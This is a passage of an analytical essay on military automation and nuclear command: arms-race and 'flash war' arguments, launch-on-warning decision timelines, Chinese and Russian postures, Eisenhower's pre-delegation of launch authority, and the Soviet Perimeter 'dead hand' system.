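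Horowitz also gives the main objection to this worry. Nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly, and a state that loses its army in three days instead of three weeks still has its nuclear-armed submarines. The objection is weaker if conventional and nuclear forces share the same radars and communications, because an attack on those systems affects both.

The faster side may not win. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has said that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing sooner.

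### Is there a race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accepts that machines must handle the close defence of ships and bases, but he worries about machine control spreading to the rest of war. He calls this a security dilemma, not an arms race, and says it could leave every state with less control. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which rivalry pushes military spending up by more than 10% a year after inflation, instead of the usual 4 to 5%. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research in the 2020 American defence budget, roughly 0.7% of the total.

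Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are much more pessimistic, arguing that these weapons are bound to cause an arms race and make crises less stable. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Wallace's test works for battleships, but letting a weapon fire without approval may cost almost nothing, so a test based on spending could miss it if the practice spread rapidly. The 2020 figure is also old. Scharre himself suggests that a better comparison is with predators and prey, which evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other.

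He also gives a historical case in which fear of a rival's weapon left both sides worse off. Germany was interested in chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

Scharre warns that officials who believe they are in a race may field weapons before testing them properly. The American V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

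The Osprey shows that a military will skip tests under pressure, but that pressure came from a budget, not a race with the Soviet Union. To show that fear of a rival has the same effect, a researcher would need a case in which officials cut tests because they thought another country was ahead. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) uses a formal model of two competing states to examine three things that might affect how willing they are to cut corners: their relative technical knowledge, how much performance they give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other.

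Militaries also face pressure not to rush automation. Horowitz points out that they want their weapons to work, and American officials have been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because it is hard to test. Scharre doesn't find this slowness very reassuring. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, who had warned of a "fundamental disadvantage" if the United States didn't automate, called that production decision "acquisition malpractice".

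### Flash crashes and flash wars

On 6 May 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes, though most of that value then returned (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2020). In a crash of this kind, one program might sell because prices are falling, which pushes them down further and causes other programs to sell, even though each program could be following a sensible rule.

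A "flash war" would be the military version. Suppose A's drones aim their targeting radar at anything that comes within five kilometres, and B's drones fire at anything that aims a targeting radar at them. Each rule might seem reasonable to the officers who wrote it. But if two patrols drift together, B's drones open fire before anyone in either country knows there is a problem.

Deaths in a flash war would be permanent, unlike a fall in share prices, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. Markets also have a regulator, and American exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that no authority can impose circuit breakers on states. A could limit its own drones to one shot before a person has to approve more, but this would help B if the attack were real. Both sides would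 be safer if both had the limit, so this is another assurance game.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes effect at once, while ships and missiles have to travel, and drones run out of ammunition. Trading programs are all connected to the same market, but most of A's weapons are usually far from B's. A flash war therefore seems most plausible between computer networks or between forces that are already close together. It might then pause long enough for people to stop it, if they could still communicate with their own weapons and believed the other side's explanation.

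A government that fears a flash war enough also has a reason to keep its people in charge, whatever its rival does.

### Reasons that need no faster rival

ARI considers the loss of communications, for example through jamming, the strongest military case for autonomy. But it points out that mistakes are also hardest to stop in these conditions, because nobody can call back a drone that has lost contact and picked the wrong target.

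Armies are also short of people. Project Maven began partly because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Cost matters too, since one operator who supervises ten drones does the work of ten operators who each fly one. A commander may also want fewer soldiers near the fighting, which is reason enough to buy robots even if the enemy has none.

Dictators may have another reason to automate. Horowitz argues that they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup, so they may like machines that a few loyal people can run from a central command post. Robert Work offered a similar hypothesis about authoritarian governments. The argument is plausible, but a ruler who replaces officers because they might disobey him wants to keep the decision for himself, so he might be especially unwilling to let a machine choose when to start a nuclear war.

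If A automates for any of these reasons, B may still think A did it to gain speed. B would then be responding to A, even though A was not responding to B.

### A threat that nobody can call off

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. Nuclear threats have a similar credibility problem. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy is threatening something close to suicide, so the enemy may not believe it. A computer programmed to launch automatically would do so regardless of the consequences.

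Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear launch makes the threat of one more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against NATO missile or air strikes on his troops. About half then read that he had threatened a nuclear attack but would make the final decision himself, while the rest read that a computer would launch automatically. The automatic threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points more than the other threat did. About 20% of those who read it were strongly opposed to defying Putin, compared with 11% of those who read that he would decide himself.

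Participants in that first experiment were told outright that a computer rather than Putin would decide. A second experiment, on about 1,060 adults, dropped this line, and a third used the milder wording on 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence in all three that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but they call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public also thought an automatic system was more likely to cause an accident, though the politicians did not.

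Everyone who read about the automatic threat also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Real governments would rarely know this. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares a commitment made in software to a driver who pulls off the wheel but has to keep it inside the car, where the other driver can't see that it has come off. The Soviet Union apparently never told the Americans about its dead hand, a partly automatic system for ensuring retaliation, so it can't have built the system to impress them.

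Weaker nuclear states seem to have the most to gain from such a threat. They can't win a conventional war against a great power, and they may fear that a first strike would destroy their few missiles or kill their leaders. Horowitz names North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, as states that might be more tempted than others to automate.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an automatic system halves the yearly risk of a nuclear attack but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of launching by mistake, and that both disasters are equally bad. Automating would lower the combined risk from 2% to 1.5% for an insecure state that starts with a 2% risk of attack, but raise it from 0.1% to 0.55% for a secure state that starts with a 0.1% risk.

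The risk of a mistake probably isn't the same for both states, which weakens this argument. A poor country is likely to have fewer radars and less money for testing. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reports that researchers also consider false alarms especially dangerous when a state doubts it could retaliate. And a stronger enemy might be tempted to disable the system early in a crisis, when the weaker state would be relying on it most.

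A state can also have this motive even if its rival has automated nothing. North Korea could want an automatic launch system because the United States is much stronger, even if American officers did everything by hand.

### What A could do instead

A state that worries about losing contact with its forces can protect its command posts and add backup communication links. Horowitz and colleagues suggest uncrewed aircraft that stay up for long periods and relay signals if satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after an attack. Both use a lot of automation to keep people in command.

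A can also make its forces harder to hit. If it moves 50 aircraft from two airfields to 25, B has to attack 25 places. If A has ten real launchers and 40 convincing dummies, B will waste four-fifths of its missiles unless it can tell which is which. Faster decisions alone won't help B pick out the dummies. Submarines protect nuclear forces better than dispersal or decoys do.

Or A can interfere with B's machines. ARI warns that an enemy can corrupt the data used to train a targeting system, or show it something designed to fool it. Sometimes the system will fail without interference. ARI's example is software trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Interference is also dangerous, because it may cause a weapon to fire at the wrong target. Interfering with a nuclear warning system would be reckless, because B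 might take it for the start of an attack.

None of this would save a ship with 43 seconds left, although decoys would help. For most other forces, the difficulty is time and money. Submarines take years to build, while a government may need only an afternoon to let its existing weapons fire without approval. A state that expects war next month might therefore have good reason to automate, even though it could have avoided the problem by spending more on protection five years earlier.

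## What does the launch-on-warning debate show about decisions made in minutes?

In the 1970s the United States had to choose between protecting its land-based missiles and planning to fire them sooner. Its Minuteman missiles stood in silos that Soviet missiles might soon be accurate enough to destroy. The Pentagon wanted to shuttle 200 new MX missiles between 5,000 shelters so that Soviet planners wouldn't know which ones to hit, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon instead put 50 MX missiles into existing silos and planned to launch all its silo missiles before Soviet warheads arrived. It adopted this plan on an "interim" basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, and the plan is still in effect.

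Launch on warning left the decision to launch with the president rather than a machine, but the president would have to make it within minutes, using sensor data, before anything had exploded.

### Before or after the warheads land

A state can ride out a nuclear attack, absorbing it and then retaliating with whatever survives. Britain can wait because it always has a missile submarine at sea. Chatham House notes that this submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire.

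Launch on warning means retaliating before the attacker's warheads land. "Launch under attack" has sometimes meant something more cautious. Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, used the term for a launch that commanders would delay until they had confirmed the attack. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the first impact. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified documents, traces this confusion through two decades of American planning.

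An official could deny having a launch-on-warning policy while planning to launch before impact, so asking what evidence a president would require is more useful than asking whether the policy exists. A report from one sensor takes the least time, and agreement between two kinds of sensor takes longer. Waiting for a confirmed nuclear explosion means waiting until at least one warhead has landed.

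A state could also strike first, perhaps because its spies report that the enemy is about to attack. Dvorkin (2015) sees no reason to believe that today's nuclear strategies have discarded striking first, launching on warning or retaliating after an attack.

### Thirty minutes, or three and a half

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach an American silo. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If American satellites take about as long, roughly 26 minutes remain before impact.

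At the other end, RAND analysts calculated in 1975 that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That leaves 19 minutes in between, close to the "about 20 minutes" that one officer mentioned to a government advisory committee in the early 1970s. But officers need some of this time to check the warning and bring the president and senior advisers into a conference. The president has less than 10 minutes to decide, according to von Hippel (2024) in *The Author Responds*.

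A submarine close to the coast could attack much sooner. In 1981 Pentagon officials considered a case in which attacks on the American command system would come only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water.

| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from close in |
|---|---|---|
| Until the attack arrives | 30 | 3.5 |
| Detection and alert | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order, launching and climbing | 7 | 7 |
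| Left for assessment, conference and decision | 19 | none (7.5 too few) |
| Of which the president has | under 10 | none |

These figures come from different decades and two countries, so the totals are approximate. But small corrections wouldn't make launch on warning feasible against a submarine attack, and the Pentagon officials concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough. Soviet submarine missiles weren't accurate enough in the mid-1970s to destroy the silos, but they could still block a launch by cutting the president off from the Minuteman crews, or by exploding above the silos to keep the Minutemen in the ground until the larger missiles arrived.

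In an intercontinental attack, the time available to decide depends almost as much on procedure as on how long the missiles take to arrive. In the early 1970s, analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas estimated that sending and carrying out a launch order would take 15 minutes rather than seven, which would leave only 11 minutes for assessment, conference and decision. They allotted 11 of the 15 minutes to the launch crews, because Air Force doctrine required that no crew try to launch until every crew was ready. Bruce Blair, then a Minuteman launch officer and later a persistent critic of launch on warning, said the analysts were using an outdated figure and that crews needed three minutes at most.

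Officials have also disagreed about whether the time is enough. In 1961, when radar gave only 15 minutes' warning, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. But in 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel thought it possible that "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear explosions.

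Ten minutes is much longer than the few seconds an officer has on a ship under missile attack, but a president can't personally check a satellite reading. Von Hippel expects Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, to press for a launch if it is convinced that the attack is real. The president would then depend for evidence on the people urging the launch, and would have little time to find anyone who disagreed.

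### Whether silo missiles are worth saving

Supporters of launching early mostly saw it as a way to deter an attack. Harold Brown, who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. A Soviet planner who aimed two warheads at a silo would waste both if the missile had already launched. The physicist Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, also thought launching under attack could strengthen deterrence, and in 1979 he discussed it as an answer to Minuteman's vulnerability.

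Launch on warning can deter an attack even if the president doesn't intend to launch, as long as the attacker can't rule it out. The RAND analysts wanted the United States to have the capability for this reason, but they advised against announcing it or making the missiles' survival depend on it. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said in 1975 that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". In his directive on nuclear war planning, Ronald Reagan likewise aimed to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how America would respond to a warning. Supporters still make this argument, and War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* adds that the option would matter more if Russia had many more warheads, because Russia could then attack the silos with a smaller share of them.

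Critics disputed the need to launch on warning. According to a witness, a furious McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never do so while he was in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Others pointed out that American submarines could threaten Soviet cities whatever happened to the silos, so launching early would save some missiles but wasn't necessary for retaliation.

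It was also unclear what the saved missiles would achieve. The United States put a launch-under-attack option into its nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. That autumn William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, complained that the option would send Minuteman missiles against "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. He thought this could provoke a major Soviet response, and that the explosions might destroy American warheads arriving in a later attack. He recommended cancelling the option.

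The more familiar objection is that the warning could be wrong. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst noted that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false, although a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. The McDonnell Douglas analysts were much less worried, arguing that two systems measuring entirely different things would almost never give matching false alarms at the same time.

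A hypothetical example shows why this might be right and how it could fail. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give one false alarm a year, each alarm lasts ten minutes, and the causes are unrelated. The two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. Now suppose that once a century, a fault in a computer that handles both signals produces false alarms from both at the same time. Double false alarms would then be about 260 times as frequent, even though the sensors themselves would be as reliable as before.

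Better sensors wouldn't help if a real missile took off by mistake. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes a computer fault in January 1984 that made a Minuteman appear to be starting its own launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to keep the missile in. If a Russian missile launched itself, American satellites would detect it correctly, but the president still wouldn't know why it had launched. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, raised this danger in 1969. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* reports that he thought launching on warning was technically possible but feared how it would work after a small or accidental Soviet attack, or a false alarm.

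John Steinbruner discussed launch under attack in *Scientific American* in 1984, and several deeply critical assessments appeared that decade. Blair kept up the criticism longest. He worried that the command system was vulnerable and that a faulty warning could lead to a launch, and he recalled that "the whole force and command system" had been geared to launching quickly. He also wrote about the risk of "jamming" a president, or forcing a decision in a crisis. A Pentagon study had made a simpler objection in 1978. It accepted that a few minutes might be enough to order retaliation, but said that a president "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to" choose so quickly.

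The critics seem to have the stronger argument for a country with submarines at sea, but their case is weaker for one that keeps most of its nuclear weapons where an enemy can hit them. The 1978 study also found that a quick launch would require a way to transfer authority if nobody could reach the president. Trying to save missiles by launching quickly could therefore lead a government to let someone other than the president make the decision.

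### Did each side copy the other?

If fear of a rival's quick decisions leads a country to speed up its own, the United States and the Soviet Union should provide an example, because both came to have missiles ready to launch within minutes. Such a spiral requires a belief that the rival would launch quickly, and there is some evidence that Soviet officials believed this of the United States. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Soviet institute that studied the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. At arms talks in 1970, the senior Soviet officer, General Ogarkov, suggested that American military manuals already assumed launch on warning. Gerard Smith, the head of the US delegation, worried that the Soviets misunderstood American policy, and he quoted the US defense secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt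 such a strategy.

Ogarkov was closer to the truth than Smith's reassurance suggested. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974.

But Soviet planners don't seem to have adopted launch on warning at that point, because their warning systems weren't good enough. They considered waiting and retaliating after an attack. Launching under attack became more plausible for them by the early 1980s, mainly because they had made some missiles tough enough to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. Blair argued that launch on warning later became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved, though specialists dispute this. The evidence so far includes no Soviet paper recommending the posture because the Americans had it, but one may exist, since Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, as the National Security Archive acknowledges.

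The American record is fuller and mostly shows fear of a disarming strike. Officials worried about the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that might carry several accurate warheads, and about submarine missiles keeping American Minuteman missiles from launching. Paul Nitze, a veteran official generally hawkish about the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he thought Minuteman's vulnerability could force the United States into it.

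Early in Jimmy Carter's presidency, American officials learned that as much as 70% of the Soviet intercontinental missile force might be ready to launch in about three minutes. If they had been copying the Soviets, we would expect someone to have argued then that America needed to be equally quick. Odom's main worry was instead that the United States might see fewer signs of Soviet preparation before an attack. He later recommended removing the quick-launch option from the American war plan.

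If B plans to launch only when A attacks, A's silos are no less safe than before. B's plan even makes a quick launch by A less useful, since A's missiles would arrive at empty silos. But a missile that can take off in three minutes to retaliate can also take off in three minutes for a surprise attack, so A might put its own missiles on higher alert, and B might respond in turn. Both sides would then have less time to decide. Although they would seem to have copied each other, each would have been reacting to the other's ability to strike.

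### China and Russia

China followed a very different policy for decades. Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes a belief among analysts that China would wait days, or even a week, before retaliating for a nuclear attack. China is now developing an "early warning counterstrike", according to the Pentagon, which considers it similar to launch on warning.

The evidence for this includes equipment and doctrine. China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and it has large radars that could check their reports. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. It has also likely loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles meant for this role. The U.S. Department of Defense qualifies most of these judgments with "probably" or "likely", and it expects China to keep practising through the rest of the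 decade. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that the Pentagon's 2025 edition focuses on newer information, so it doesn't repeat everything the Pentagon believes.

A 2013 Chinese military textbook said that after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles, China could fire back before they exploded. It argued that this would be compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have launched. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, notes that the 2020 edition dropped the passage but emphasised high alert and rapid response. China doesn't officially acknowledge a launch-on-warning posture.

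Chinese officers know that American and Russian missiles can launch quickly, so China may be imitating them. The officers had known this for a long time without China doing the same, but that doesn't rule out imitation, because until recently China also lacked the satellites and radars needed to do so. The reasons given in Chinese sources are better evidence. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on many Chinese sources that Western scholars rarely use. He finds that Chinese leaders considered their 1980s force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary. They feared that American strikes could destroy most of their missiles and that American missile defences could stop the rest.

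This fear concerns both intentions and the ability to strike, and neither depends on how Americans make decisions. It also fits a warning in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), published before most of the buildup, that American capabilities could strongly pressure China either to expand its forces or to abandon its existing strategy, perhaps for launch on warning. China's submarine force still has real limits, according to Zhang, so China can't rely on it as heavily as Britain relies on its own.

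Other motives may have contributed. Cheng mentions a possible war over Taiwan and Xi Jinping's wish for greater national power, and calls Xi's reasons "ultimately a mystery". She also writes that Washington considers American missile defences a response to many threats, while Beijing believes they are aimed at China. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, similarly argues that widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate design, increasingly shape the nuclear relationship.

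Russia is more open about launching before impact. Vladimir Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia would strike back on warning. The doctrine Russia published in 2020 lists reliable data about an incoming ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Still, Russia doesn't necessarily have to launch early. Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes Russia's emphasis on mobile launchers, which are more likely than fixed silos to survive an attack.

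In Russia, too, officials have argued mostly about American weapons. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes a 2010 debate in which some senior figures wanted the option of striking first to counter fast American conventional missiles. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, didn't think such a threat was credible.

### What AI could do with the minutes

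Checking and conferring would take roughly nine minutes in an intercontinental attack. If software cut that to five, the president could have 14 minutes to decide instead of ten.

Some of the necessary tools are under development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was building for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is behaving oddly. Detecting sensor problems could be especially useful because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms. Software would be less useful for working out why somebody had launched a missile, which Agahi says depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

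Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real attacks from false alarms and to give leaders more time. But some signs suggest that the Chinese military might prefer to use that time to respond faster. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports praise for a Rocket Force research director who removed security measures that slowed command. It also cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. American military analysts were more concerned about false alarms.

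The history of American satellites suggests that a state could easily end up using better sensors to support launching on warning. In 1968 Strategic Air Command planners called firing on warning "the best military answer" to a submarine attack on the silos, but considered it "politically unacceptable". They expected new warning systems to make it more acceptable. Satellites then increased the warning time from 15 minutes to nearly 30, with fewer false reports. This helped make it practical to launch before impact, and within a decade that option was in the war plan. A president who planned to ride out an attack could instead have used the extra minutes to prepare for it.

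AI could repeat this if officers trusted its assessments enough to expect an answer from the president in five minutes instead of ten. The president would still decide, with better information but less time to question it. This could happen even if the rival had automated nothing, because fear of losing the silos would be enough.

Speed could also weaken the protection of using two types of sensor. American procedure requires two different sources, usually satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before retaliation. Chinese researchers are working on software that merges data from many sensors into a single assessment. Merging can correct for one noisy sensor, but it may leave officers unable to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile or whether one strong signal outweighed a weak one. A flaw in the merging software could then affect the data from all the sensors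 at once, as with the shared computer in the earlier illustration.

Richter and Tom don't think China is likely to automate retaliation itself, and a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper has cited past false alarms as a reason not to. They suggest looking for software that assesses each type of sensor separately, which would be a sign that China requires two independent confirmations. They have found few signs of this in Chinese military journals so far, but admit that outsiders can't be confident about a system this secret.

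## Has fear of a rival made nuclear states delegate launch decisions before?

In the 1950s, American officials worried that a Soviet attack might kill the president, or cut him off from the armed forces, before he could give any orders. By the 1970s, Soviet officials feared a similar attack on their leaders in Moscow. The United States turned to pre-delegation, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a "dead hand" system of sensors and rockets.

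Both governments gave up some control over nuclear weapons because they feared a rival. How well this supports the claim that automation spreads by fear depends on whether they feared the rival's missiles or the way the rival made decisions.

### Eisenhower's instructions

On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, trace the policy from there. Officials took more than two years to turn the authorisation into detailed instructions, which Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published with some passages still secret. Four kinds of attack could trigger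 them:

- A submarine launches missiles at the United States.
- Missiles or aircraft attack a major American force.
- Soviet or Chinese forces make a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupy.
- The United States itself comes under nuclear attack.

Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them.

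The third kind of attack did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, Burr points out, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations, but he accepted the risk because he didn't expect the Soviets to launch an attack that would get them destroyed. He also tightened the wording himself, because he didn't want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

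A later plan, Project Furtherance, was cruder in at least one respect. It provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or missing, so China could have been destroyed for something the Soviet Union did. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders retaliate against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

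Two fears led to this delegation. One was that bombers would be within range of the defences only briefly. Eisenhower's earliest instructions, from the mid-1950s, covered nuclear weapons for air defence, and the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes plans to use thousands of them against Soviet bombers. Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation was strongest for these weapons, since they would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada instead of enemy territory. The case is much like the one for letting a ship's computer fire at incoming missiles.

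The other fear was that a surprise attack would destroy Washington and the government with it. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if that happened. Neither fear concerned how Soviet officers made decisions.

Pre-delegation also cost almost nothing, because it took only a letter to seven commanders. Communications that could survive any attack would have been very expensive, and engineers might not have been able to build them at all. But a commander who can't reach the president needs everything required to issue a valid order, so an unauthorised order would look genuine to everyone who received it. The system therefore relied on the commanders' restraint. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, a case that none of the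 four triggers in the later instructions covered.

It isn't clear whether or when the policy ended. Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the 1950s provisions. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair wrote that variants lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect.

### What Moscow feared

The best evidence of Soviet motives comes from interviews with retired officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected many of them for the Pentagon. One was with Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. He said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first.

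American policy gave Soviet officials some reason to fear an attack on their leadership in particular. Press accounts of a 1980 White House directive on nuclear strategy suggested that the United States might target Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. In late 1983, the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, reasoned that they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. American officials said the Pershing II couldn't reach Moscow either, but this didn't reassure him.

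Kataev partly blamed his own government. In a separate interview in the declassified file *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, he called the Soviet decision to put SS-20 missiles in Europe thoughtless, because "in response to this we got the Pershings". That looks like a spiral, but one in which each side was responding to the other's missiles.

The Pershing II can't have been the original reason for Perimeter. Blair dates the idea to the 1970s, and Korobushin said a system able to order missile launches existed by 1977. The project began out of fear of the kind of threat the new missiles posed, and they may have made it more urgent.

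### How the order would have travelled

Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, pieced together the workings of Perimeter from Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. By his account, it would have worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the bunker to act by itself.
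2. Equipment in the bunker watches for two things: a break in communications with the general staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it detects both, it forms a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets carry radio transmitters. They take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles launch from silos and trucks, whether or not their own crews do anything.

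The Soviets tested the relay on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and sent the launch order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and saw what looked like a routine test.

The test showed that a rocket could deliver the order, but not whether a person had to send it. Blair mentions a small team in the bunker that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automatic. The crew has more responsibility in the account on Daily Kos (2009), which closely matches the one in the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. In that account, three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist of three conditions: someone had switched the system on, they had lost all contact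 with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were met, the officers had the power to launch.

Even an officer free to refuse would have found the evidence harder to check than Petrov did, because the system involved the crew only after they had lost contact with the leadership.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Hoffman found that some Soviet planners worried that operators might have pangs of conscience and refuse to launch, so they tried to push through a design run by computers. They drew up plans for this fully automatic version, the true "Dead Hand", but backed off because it was too risky, according to the account on Daily Kos.

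### Did anyone build the automatic version?

The people who should know disagree:

| Witness | Position | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, missile forces | It exists, and nobody needs to push a button. It stays off until a crisis. |
| Kataev | Former Communist Party defence adviser | Leaders release a block, and sensors then fire the command rockets. |
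| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who designed the trigger | The chief of the general staff rejected it, and it "was never realized". |
| Andrian Danilevich | General staff strategist | The Soviets explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped. |

Surikov also told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who, nine months earlier, had described it to Hines as working.

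Korobushin may have confused the command rockets, which certainly existed, with the sensors, which may never have been built. He may also have wanted Americans to believe in an automatic system. But Surikov could also have been wrong, if someone revived his design without telling him.

It seems more likely that Surikov's design was rejected. He named the officials who approved it and the one who turned it down, and he had no obvious reason to invent a failure of his own. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents Danilevich's account alongside the others, and it agrees with Surikov's. So does *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the reference work on Russian nuclear forces that Pavel Podvig edited. According to the chapter, the original plan was for a leader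 to switch Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would then launch unless somebody sent an order to stop within a set time. Officials worried that nobody would be able to stop it. By all indications they never deployed that version, and a person in a command centre has to order the rockets to launch.

This chapter draws on Blair's later work and on the writings of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, so it is not fully independent evidence. The Russian government has confirmed little about Perimeter. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, notes that the defence ministry dates the system's introduction to 1986 and that the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Claims that it runs on artificial intelligence are unconfirmed.

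### Project RYaN and Able Archer

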